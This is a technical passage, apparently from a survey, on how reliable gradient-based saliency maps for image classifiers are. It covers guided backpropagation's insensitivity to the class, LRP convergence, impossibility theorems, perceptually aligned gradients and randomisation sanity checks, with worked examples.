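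The theoretical argument for the insensitivity to the class is weaker. Nie and colleagues claim that all units in the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16 send back nearly the same map, so any non-negative mixture of these maps also gives nearly that map. As evidence, they show that the weights leading into two randomly chosen units have similar histograms. But a histogram does not record the position of each weight, so two units could have identical histograms and respond to opposite corners of the image.

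The evidence for trained networks therefore has to come from measurements. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed the distance between the maps for two random classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in the trained VGG-16 and in a random one. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are insensitive to the class, but not that the plain gradient is informative, because its distance was also large in the random network, which has learned nothing about the classes.

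In another test, Nie and colleagues altered the photograph of a panda so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice, and VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed significantly, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. A user who looked to the guided map to explain the mistake would have seen the same panda as before. They report similar maps, but with grid-like textures, for ResNet-50, a deeper network whose skip connections carry signals past some layers.

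The maps still depend on the model in some ways. Zheng and colleagues found that in a trained VGG-16 the leaves and branches around a bird vanish from the map while the bird's edges remain. When they removed most of the weights in the later layers instead of randomising them, for instance keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that such maps show the information from the image that the model used, and that one should not read them as importance scores. To test this, they used the maps as input images for a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. When the network made the same decision from the map as from the original image, that decision was more often correct. This supports treating guided backpropagation as a picture of what gets through the network, but not as an explanation of why the network chose one class over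 another.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, also lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the standard checks because it modifies the rules of backpropagation.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also produce clear maps that hardly change with the class, although they have no backward ReLU. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why. In LRP-α1β0, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, uses the same rule at layers that follow a ReLU. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a chain of such matrices loses information about where the relevance started.

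Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Starting the relevance at class A gives the first column of the product of the layers' matrices, and starting it at class B gives the second.

| Number of layers | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
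| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After one layer the two maps rank the units in opposite orders. After four they are almost the same. Each multiplication replaces the two columns with positive mixtures of the previous ones, so they stay inside the cone that those columns span, and the cone shrinks. Sixt and colleagues prove that an endless chain of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, provided the matrices themselves settle down to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A matrix of rank 1 has the form C = cγᵀ, and multiplying it by any vector v gives

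Cv = c × (γ · v)

The result is always a multiple of c. The chosen class affects it only through the number γ · v, which can change the map's strength or flip its sign. Rescaling removes any difference in strength.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so how close they come to this limit has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass with pairs of random vectors in place of the class and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. They did this for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images and five random vectors for each. Nearly all the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. These methods also produced almost the same map for a random class as for the correct one, with a structural similarity close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

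DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights transfer amounts between the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this transfer, DeepLIFT became two separate chains of non-negative matrices and converged like the other rules. The true gradient does not converge either, because its matrices contain negative entries, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also avoid convergence.

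The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so it can't be written as a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their tests of the method and refer to Nie and colleagues for the explanation. They suggest that researchers took so long to notice because most photographs in the standard datasets contain a single object, so a map that outlines the object looks right for the class. They also point to an earlier finding that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, for instance when they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The network may therefore use a crisply outlined shape less than a viewer would think.

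### Attempts to recover the class

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, dispute the claim that guided backpropagation contains no information about the class. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs with several kinds of object and made a guided map for each class present. The maps marked almost exactly the same pixels, as the theory predicts. But before rescaling, their average values differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. Ordinary displays hide this difference because they rescale each map.

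This measurement gives little information about where the evidence is. Two maps can differ in strength by a factor of five and still be the same picture, as the two-pixel network showed with a factor of four. Gu and Tresp derive a better test from it. They divide each map by its total, separately for each colour channel, subtract one class's map from the other's, and keep the positive part. If the maps were exact multiples of each other, nothing would be left, but in their examples something is. For an altered photograph of a vulture that the network misclassified as a kite, the difference map shifted from the head to the wings. They also changed the marked pixels in altered images that the network had misclassified, and this restored its accuracy more than changing the pixels marked by the other methods did.

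The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nie and colleagues calculate that guided maps are almost the same for every class, and Gu and Tresp extract information from the small remaining difference. An ordinary guided map still shows mostly what the classes have in common. Sixt and colleagues are sceptical of such repairs, and write that a similar subtraction for LRP leaves the underlying convergence in place. Gu and Tresp's evidence is also thin, since their short workshop paper has a handful of pictures and one accuracy curve.

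Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, changes the backward rule itself. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, start from the idea that the plain gradient is noisy because networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs. Their rule admits a signal only where a unit contributes enough to the output. With a for the unit's activation, and R and T for the signals above and below the ReLU as before:

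T = R if a × R > τ, otherwise 0

The threshold τ is a percentile of the products a × R in each layer, usually the 98th, so only the top 2% of units pass anything on. Finally, the method multiplies the result by the image and drops negative values. With τ = 0, the method is guided backpropagation times the image. Kim and colleagues observed that the maps stay close to this result for percentiles between 20 and 80, and become selective only above 80. For an image of a butterfly, a percentile above 95 left mainly the spots on its wings.

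Kim and colleagues argue that the proof by Nie and colleagues does not apply to RectGrad, because the product of activation and signal is not normally distributed and the threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the test with altered images. The RectGrad maps often changed greatly when the classification did, though sometimes no method's maps changed much. They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels from small photographs and retrained the network. Its accuracy, averaged over the amount deleted, was 0.539 with RectGrad's ranking, 0.550 with that of guided backpropagation and 0.556 with a random order. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, so RectGrad did slightly better than the other two.

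Later work contradicts the claim that RectGrad is sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues tested it with the recommended 98th percentile and placed it among the methods whose maps do not depend on the later layers. Zheng and colleagues extended the recovery theorem to a family of rules that includes RectGrad and does not require normal distributions. The test with altered images is also the weaker test of class sensitivity, because altering an image changes both the predicted class and the activations, which RectGrad uses directly. Its maps can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the class. The same test is more informative for guided backpropagation, whose map of the panda stayed the same even though the predicted class and the activations had both changed.

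## What the plain gradient does and does not say about a prediction

The plain gradient has no backward ReLU, so the arguments against guided backpropagation do not apply to it. It is the exact derivative of a logit, so by definition it correctly describes how the logit would respond to a very small change in each pixel. People who look at saliency maps usually want to know something broader, such as whether a classifier would still predict "wolf" without the snow. Whether the derivative helps with that depends on the network, the output being differentiated, and the size of the change.

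### Why the picture looks noisy

SmoothGrad rests on the conjecture that derivatives in a ReLU network jump between nearly identical images. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied such jumps to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. Their simplest network takes one number as input and outputs another, with 200 randomly weighted ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted up and down, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input could not be predicted from its value at the next, 0.016 away.

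They explain this by counting paths. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output that run only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, the products of different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that both inputs activate. Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both, which gives

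correlation = (1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decay. In a simple network that has them, the correlation after L layers is (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 after ten. If the network also normalises the signals in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect this "shattering" to decrease during training, but their analysis does not cover training. Their assumption about how many active units two inputs share also describes unrelated inputs. Two copies of a photograph that differ invisibly share far more, so the formula does not predict how much their gradients differ. Shattering also concerns changes from one input to the next, whereas the noise that viewers notice is variation between neighbouring pixels of a single map. For example, a linear classifier with scattered weights has a speckled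 map that is the same for every input.

Kim and colleagues claim that the speckle comes from irrelevant features. To support this, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixels. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the original images, but its gradient was nonzero on the patch. They conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, but add that not all noise need correspond to irrelevant features.

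That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment does not show that any derivative was wrong. The patch carries no information about the label in the data, but training does not force the network's response to it to be exactly zero. If the logit responds to the patch, a nonzero gradient there is correct. The gradient can also be correct in cases of feature leakage, where it marks a spot at which a cue appears only in other images.

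Even if every dot in the speckle is an accurate derivative, a viewer who takes bright dots in the background as a sign that the background decided the classification will often be wrong. In 100 correctly classified images, Kim and colleagues switched off intermediate features in random order, either on the object or in the background, and measured the correct logit's lead over the next highest. Removing object features reduced the lead much more than removing background features.

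Saturation causes the opposite problem, a map that is dark where it should be bright. Take the saturating function from the discussion of integrated gradients and add a weak second pixel:

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.01x₂

At x = (2, 1), the first pixel accounts for 1 of the score of 1.01, but its derivative is zero because the function has flattened out. The gradient is (0, 0.01), so after rescaling the second pixel has full brightness and the first is black. Saturation can therefore also make a map look noisier, because rescaling amplifies the weak derivatives that remain.

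### The same function added to every logit

Classifiers output probabilities, but most saliency maps differentiate a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this matters. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the logits. The softmax function computes the probability of class i as

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit does not change the network's probabilities for any image. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(fᵢ) × exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in the softmax numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The classification and the training loss therefore stay the same too. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

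Suppose an image has two pixels, the logits are 2x₁ for class A and x₁ for class B, and the added function is 10x₂.

| Quantity | Original network | After adding 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class A | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Logit of class B | x₁ | x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Probability of A at x = (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the logit of A | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of the logit of B | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
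| Gradient of the difference, A minus B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The second pixel has no effect on either network's probabilities, yet it is five times as bright as the first pixel in the second network's map for class A. That map correctly shows the derivative of the logit, but it doesn't describe the classification, because the second pixel raises both logits equally.

The gradient of the difference does not change, so it is a better quantity to explain. It answers the question of why the network favours A over B. With more than two classes, one can differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

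∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)

This is a probability-weighted average of the differences between class i and each other class, and g cancels from each difference. In the example it gives (0.27, 0) for both networks. Subtracting the mean of all logits from the logit of class A also removes g and gives (0.5, 0). All these maps look the same after rescaling when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are a thousand, because the log-probability gives most weight to the closest rivals and the mean weights all classes equally. The user therefore has to choose which comparison the map should show.

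The probability's dependence on the other classes is therefore an advantage when explaining a classification, although it is the usual reason for preferring the logit. It causes a problem when the network is very confident. At a probability of 0.999, the weights of all the rival classes add up to only 0.001, so the gradient of the log-probability is tiny, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects left over from training can dominate it. Two functions can also be close everywhere and still have very different derivatives. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative by up to 10. Differentiating a better output therefore removes the ambiguity in the logits but doesn't guarantee that the gradient describes anything large enough to affect a prediction.

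How much this affects ordinary networks has to be measured. Standard training adjusts the probabilities and doesn't directly constrain the part that all logits share, so there is no reason to expect that part to be zero, though it is probably not as extreme as 10x₂ in the example. A quick check is to compare the logit's map with the map of a difference between two logits. Someone can also deliberately alter a network's maps without changing its predictions, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) illustrates with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

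### A constant added to the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, also compared pairs of networks with identical predictions, but their pairs differ in how the computer stores the image. A program can store white as 1 and black as 0, or it can subtract 1 from everything and store white as 0 and black as −1. If the network's first layer has a constant term, that term can absorb the change. For a linear model S = w · x + b and a constant m added to the input, the new constant term is

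b′ = b − w · m

so that w · (x + m) + b′ = w · x + b. In a deep network, the same correction in the first layer leaves every later computation as it was.

Suppose the score is S = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and the image's first pixel is white and its second is black. In the first encoding, the image is (1, 0) and the score is 3. In the second, the image is (0, −1) and the constant term becomes 6, so the score is still −3 + 6 = 3.

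| Map | White 1, black 0 | White 0, black −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |

The plain gradient stays the same because it consists of the weights, which have not changed. Gradient times input moves all the credit from the white pixel to the black one and reverses its sign. It therefore lacks what Kindermans and colleagues call input invariance, a property they argue a reliable method must have.

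One defence of the product is that it compares the image with an input of zeros. That input is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the two maps show different comparisons. This defence works well for integrated gradients, because the user chooses the baseline and can shift it along with the data. But with gradient times input, the comparison depends on a preprocessing step that the person looking at the map may not know about. For example, programs often subtract the average colour of the training images, and the product then compares the photograph with a uniform patch of that colour.

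Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each that classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. When the added constant was a checkered pattern instead of a uniform value, integrated gradients also failed with a black baseline, because the darkest uniform image was no longer the shifted version of a black one.

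Passing this test is weak evidence for a method, since a method that ignores the class could still pass. Guided backpropagation passes because it depends only on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither.

### What complete maps cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients guarantee nothing for many questions about how a network responds to changes, even though they avoid saturation and satisfy axioms that the plain gradient violates. The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of one function per input, each input gets the score that its own function alone would give it. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does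 SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

When the input is a single pixel, a complete method must give that pixel the score f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the function does between the baseline and x. The following functions are all continuous, and small ReLU networks can compute them exactly. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 1.

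| f(x) | Score of the pixel | Effect of raising it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| −x up to 0.5, then x − 1 | 0 | Output rises |

When a pixel's score is 1, changing the pixel may raise the output, lower it or leave it the same, and a score of 0 does not mean that the output ignores the pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to networks with many inputs. They prove that for any score and any behaviour near the image, some network in the class has both.

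The theorem turns this into a statement about decisions. A user looks at the map and has to decide between two hypotheses about the network, for instance that raising a pixel raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, taken for the worst case among all networks for which it holds. Sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability of correctly choosing the second. For every decision rule that uses only the map,

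specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the map and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the pixel must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must lie outside the range of interest. A black baseline works for any pixel that is bright enough. Second, the class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and the common methods give correct answers for them.

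A worst-case result shows that users need a further reason to trust integrated gradients, such as knowledge about the data or the training, but it does not show that the method fails on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, where the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the derivative in at least a quarter of cases.

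They then trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and took 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its score predicted the direction of the effect and whether it predicted that the output would be unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some simple tabular datasets, but on images they were also near random guessing.

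These experiments test single pixels, but people read saliency maps by region. A single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier, so its effect is hard to predict, and a map that is useless for single pixels might still identify an important region. However, the theorem extends to groups of pixels, so there is no guarantee for regions either.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient perfectly identifies whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a pixel, a task on which complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to beat random guessing. But if the derivative jumps over short distances, this guarantee may hold only for changes too small for anyone to care about. In the image experiments, results were similar for ranges from 50% down to 1%, so the gradient may have been unreliable even at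 1%.

What the theorems leave open is to measure the network's response directly. To find out whether a pixel matters within a range δ, a user can try n random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the pixel, and the user wants to detect effects of size ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this procedure never raises a false alarm and that

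sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the network are enough for a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000. The procedure is practical only for specific questions about a few features, which a user can often answer without a saliency map.

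### Networks whose gradients look like the object

The plain gradient isn't always noisy. Adversarial training makes networks resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in the image. Each training step searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match human perception much better than those of ordinary networks. They plotted the gradient of the loss, which does not change when the same function is added to every logit. They also used no backward ReLU, so the picture shows a true derivative.

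Tsipras and colleagues suggest that robust training removes a network's response to changes that people don't notice, so the network relies on features that people do notice. They illustrate this with artificial data in which the label is +1 or −1 and one strong feature equals the label in 95% of cases. There are also many weak features, which are mostly noise. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.04 towards the label. Their average has the same shift but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is almost always right. But an adversary who moves every weak feature by 0.08 away from the label changes the shift to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

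The averaging classifier's gradient is a uniform haze over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's is a single bright spot. The second map is far easier to read, but both describe their classifiers exactly. The averaging classifier uses thousands of weak cues, so a method that cleaned up the haze would make its map less faithful.

The decision boundary, the set of images at which the classifier switches from one class to another, offers a geometric explanation of why a robust classifier's gradient can resemble the image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, credit Etmann and colleagues (2019) with connecting robustness to the gradient's alignment with the image in small-scale settings such as MNIST. The connection is exact for a linear classifier w · x with no constant term, whose gradient is w. The distance from an image x to the boundary is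 |w · x|/|w|, which for an image of given length is largest when w points in the same direction as x. For the image (3, 4), a classifier with weights (3, 4) has its boundary at a distance of 5, while one with weights (4, −2) has it at 0.9. The first is more robust at this image, and its gradient is identical to the image. Guided backpropagation may produce an equally convincing map, but that map resembles the image because the method's rules copy parts of it, not because of how the classifier responds.

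*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more general account. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin sheet, or manifold, among them. Any small change to an image can be split into a part along the sheet, which leads to another natural image, and a part that leaves the sheet. Suppose that for a two-pixel image the sheet runs in the direction (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, 1). The gradient splits into (2, 2) along the sheet and (1, −1) off it, with squared lengths of 8 and 2, so a fifth of its squared length lies off the sheet. The output's average squared response to small random noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so a fifth of that response also comes from changes that leave the sheet. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two fractions are always equal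 if the noise is small enough, so a network that responds little to unnatural changes must have gradients that look like natural changes.

Srinivas and colleagues divide the image into signal, which carries information about the label, and distractor, which is independent of it. A classifier that computes the true class probabilities has a gradient only in the signal, since changing the distractor does not change those probabilities. They hypothesise that gradients look readable exactly when they lie in the signal, and that the gradients of robust networks come close to doing so. The second hypothesis is surprising because robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. But the network must still respond to the signal to classify real images, so most of the reduction in sensitivity can fall on the distractor.

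As a test, they trained networks with several robust methods and compared the networks' gradients with those of a generative model, a program that has learned what natural images look like. The similarity correlated well with how much more robust a network was off the sheet than on it. This correlation is better evidence than a few attractive pictures. In 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* had cautioned that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rested mostly on visualisations.

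The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues pose a problem for the first hypothesis. Each of the 10,000 weak features carries a little information about the label, so by this definition all of them belong to the signal, yet the gradient of an optimal classifier would still be unreadable. A gradient that lies in the signal is readable only if people can see the signal. The division between signal and background also fails when the background is correlated with the label, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge for datasets with many classes. Snow that usually appears behind wolves is also signal, so a robust classifier that uses it could have a readable gradient on the snow.

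Srinivas and Fleuret propose a related reason why even ordinary networks have some structure in their logit gradients. One can treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as the network's implicit estimate, up to a constant factor, of how likely image x and class i are to occur together. The gradient of the logit then points towards images that are more typical of the class. It reflects what members of the class look like, which may not be what distinguishes them from other classes. If all cats and dogs in a dataset have fur, for example, fur makes an image more typical of both classes but doesn't help tell them apart.

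To test this account, Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained in the ordinary way, one to improve the implicit estimate, one to make it worse, and one only with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients from random starting points, and tested whether an independent classifier could recognise the class. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the one with the improved estimate, 16% from the one with the worsened estimate, and 80% from the one with the gradient penalty, though nobody had trained that last network to model images. The logit gradients of the gradient-penalty and improved-estimate networks also looked the most readable. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training produces a partly accurate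 estimate.

Readable gradients are therefore evidence about a model, in that they accompany a particular kind of response. The link also holds in the other direction: Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception and found that this made them more robust. But much of a readable map's content may come from the photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of their different networks to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The gradients of the versions with the gradient penalty and the improved estimate predicted which pixels the ordinary network could do without better than its own gradient did. A map from another network cannot reflect the ordinary network's peculiarities, so it presumably succeeded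 because it located the object, on which both networks depend. If a network relied on some unusual cue, the same map could be readable but wrong about what that network used.

Adversarial training can make saliency maps more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three datasets, using 1,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the plain gradient from 0.49 to 0.68. This index is 0 if all pixels score equally and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. The maps also changed less when the image got slightly noisier, but they changed more relative to the change in the logits, with a score of 2.55 against 2.33, where lower is better. On all three datasets, adversarial training could thus make the map shift even when the prediction stayed the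 same and the logits barely moved.

Bhusal and colleagues counter this by blurring the feature maps in an early layer of the network during adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, the instability score had risen from 11.03 to 13.12, and blurring lowered it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, blurring lowered it only from 2.55 to 2.54, so the benefit depends on the dataset. Still, 65 study participants rated maps from networks trained with blurring as more sufficient and trustworthy.

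All these readable maps describe the retrained network. A developer who keeps the ordinary network can't use them to explain its predictions, because it may rely on different features. Adopting the retrained network gives the developer a readable map of the model in use, but that model is usually less accurate. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of Bhusal and colleagues' network fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when blurring was added.

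## Experiments that randomise the model or the labels

Much of the content of a readable saliency map can come from the photograph rather than the model, and nobody can tell how much by looking at the map. One way to find out is to keep the same photograph and change the model. Adebayo and colleagues did this in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" with two tests, which other researchers have since used to accept or reject many saliency methods.

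The argument for these experiments concerns invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's maps unchanged. Every method has some, and they can be desirable. Integrated gradients, for instance, gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. An invariance rules a method out only if the user's task depends on what changed. A developer looking for faults in a network needs maps that respond to its weights, because the weights hold everything it has learned. And if the map for a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

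An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, has both of these invariances. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a classification, even if its output looks like a saliency map.

### The two tests

The model test compares the map of a trained network with the map of a network that has the same architecture but random weights. Adebayo and colleagues applied it in steps to Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a method they call cascading randomisation. They randomised the weights of the output layer first, then moved towards the input one block of layers at a time, recomputing the map at each step, until no trained weights were left after 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. They also ran the test on a convolutional and a fully connected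 network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its outputs matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network could only do this by memorising each image, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Unlike the model test, this can reveal that a method's maps respond to the weights in general but not to the connection between images and labels. They ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the images are simple and the backgrounds black.

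### Measuring how alike two maps are

Both tests need a way to say whether two maps are similar. One measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, n is the number of pixels and no scores are tied,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values, and the two versions can give very different results. For example, ranked from the lowest score, the pixels of the maps (4, 3, −2, −1) and (4, −3, 2, −1) have ranks (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2). The differences are 0, 2, −2 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. In absolute value both maps are (4, 3, 2, 1),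 so the correlation is 1, and a program that drops the signs draws the same picture for both.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps A and B within a small window that moves across the image:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of the scores in the window, σ² is their variance and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Another measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps.

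Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and noise with other noise, to learn what a high value means. The averages were close to zero for every measure, and the largest was 0.078.

### Results by method

| Method | Weights randomised from the top down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks up into separate patches |
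| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, object stays visible | Signs change, object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Randomising single layers gave similar results. They also give the example of a network that estimates bone age from X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map for a child's hand is almost indistinguishable from the map produced by the same architecture with entirely random weights, so a doctor who found the first map convincing would have the same reason to trust the second.

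Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Similarity to the original maps stayed high when measured by SSIM, the HOG measure or rank correlation of absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

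The measures also disagree about Grad-CAM. By SSIM it scored as high as the two guided methods, although Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass. The high score may come from how SSIM treats flat areas. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the photograph, so its maps are nearly flat within the five-pixel windows they used. If two windows have equal means and unrelated patterns, SSIM reduces to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With the common value of 0.0036 for C₂, this is 0.04 if both standard deviations are 0.2, but 0.95 if they are 0.01. Comparisons with random noise do not reveal the problem, because noise is never flat. Guided backpropagation maps also have large empty areas, which raise their SSIM, so judging them also requires the pictures and the other measures.

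Adebayo and colleagues then compared the methods with an edge detector. For three photographs, its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They also set everything except the edges of a photograph to zero and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because a map that outlines a bird also marks its beak and wings, which a viewer may already expect the network to use.

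In 2020 they revised the paper to correct a bug in the guided backpropagation experiments and wrote that the conclusions stand. Other groups, including Sixt and colleagues on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, have since obtained the same result for this method with their own code, so the result does not depend on the faulty experiments.

The paper's summary nevertheless overstates the results when it calls some methods independent of both the model and the training data. Guided backpropagation maps did change when the labels were shuffled. Nie and colleagues also found that more of the background disappears from these maps as more convolutional layers receive their trained weights. The evidence supports the narrower claim that guided backpropagation barely responds to the upper layers, where the network combines features into a decision about the class.

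### Signs, black pixels and the multiplied image

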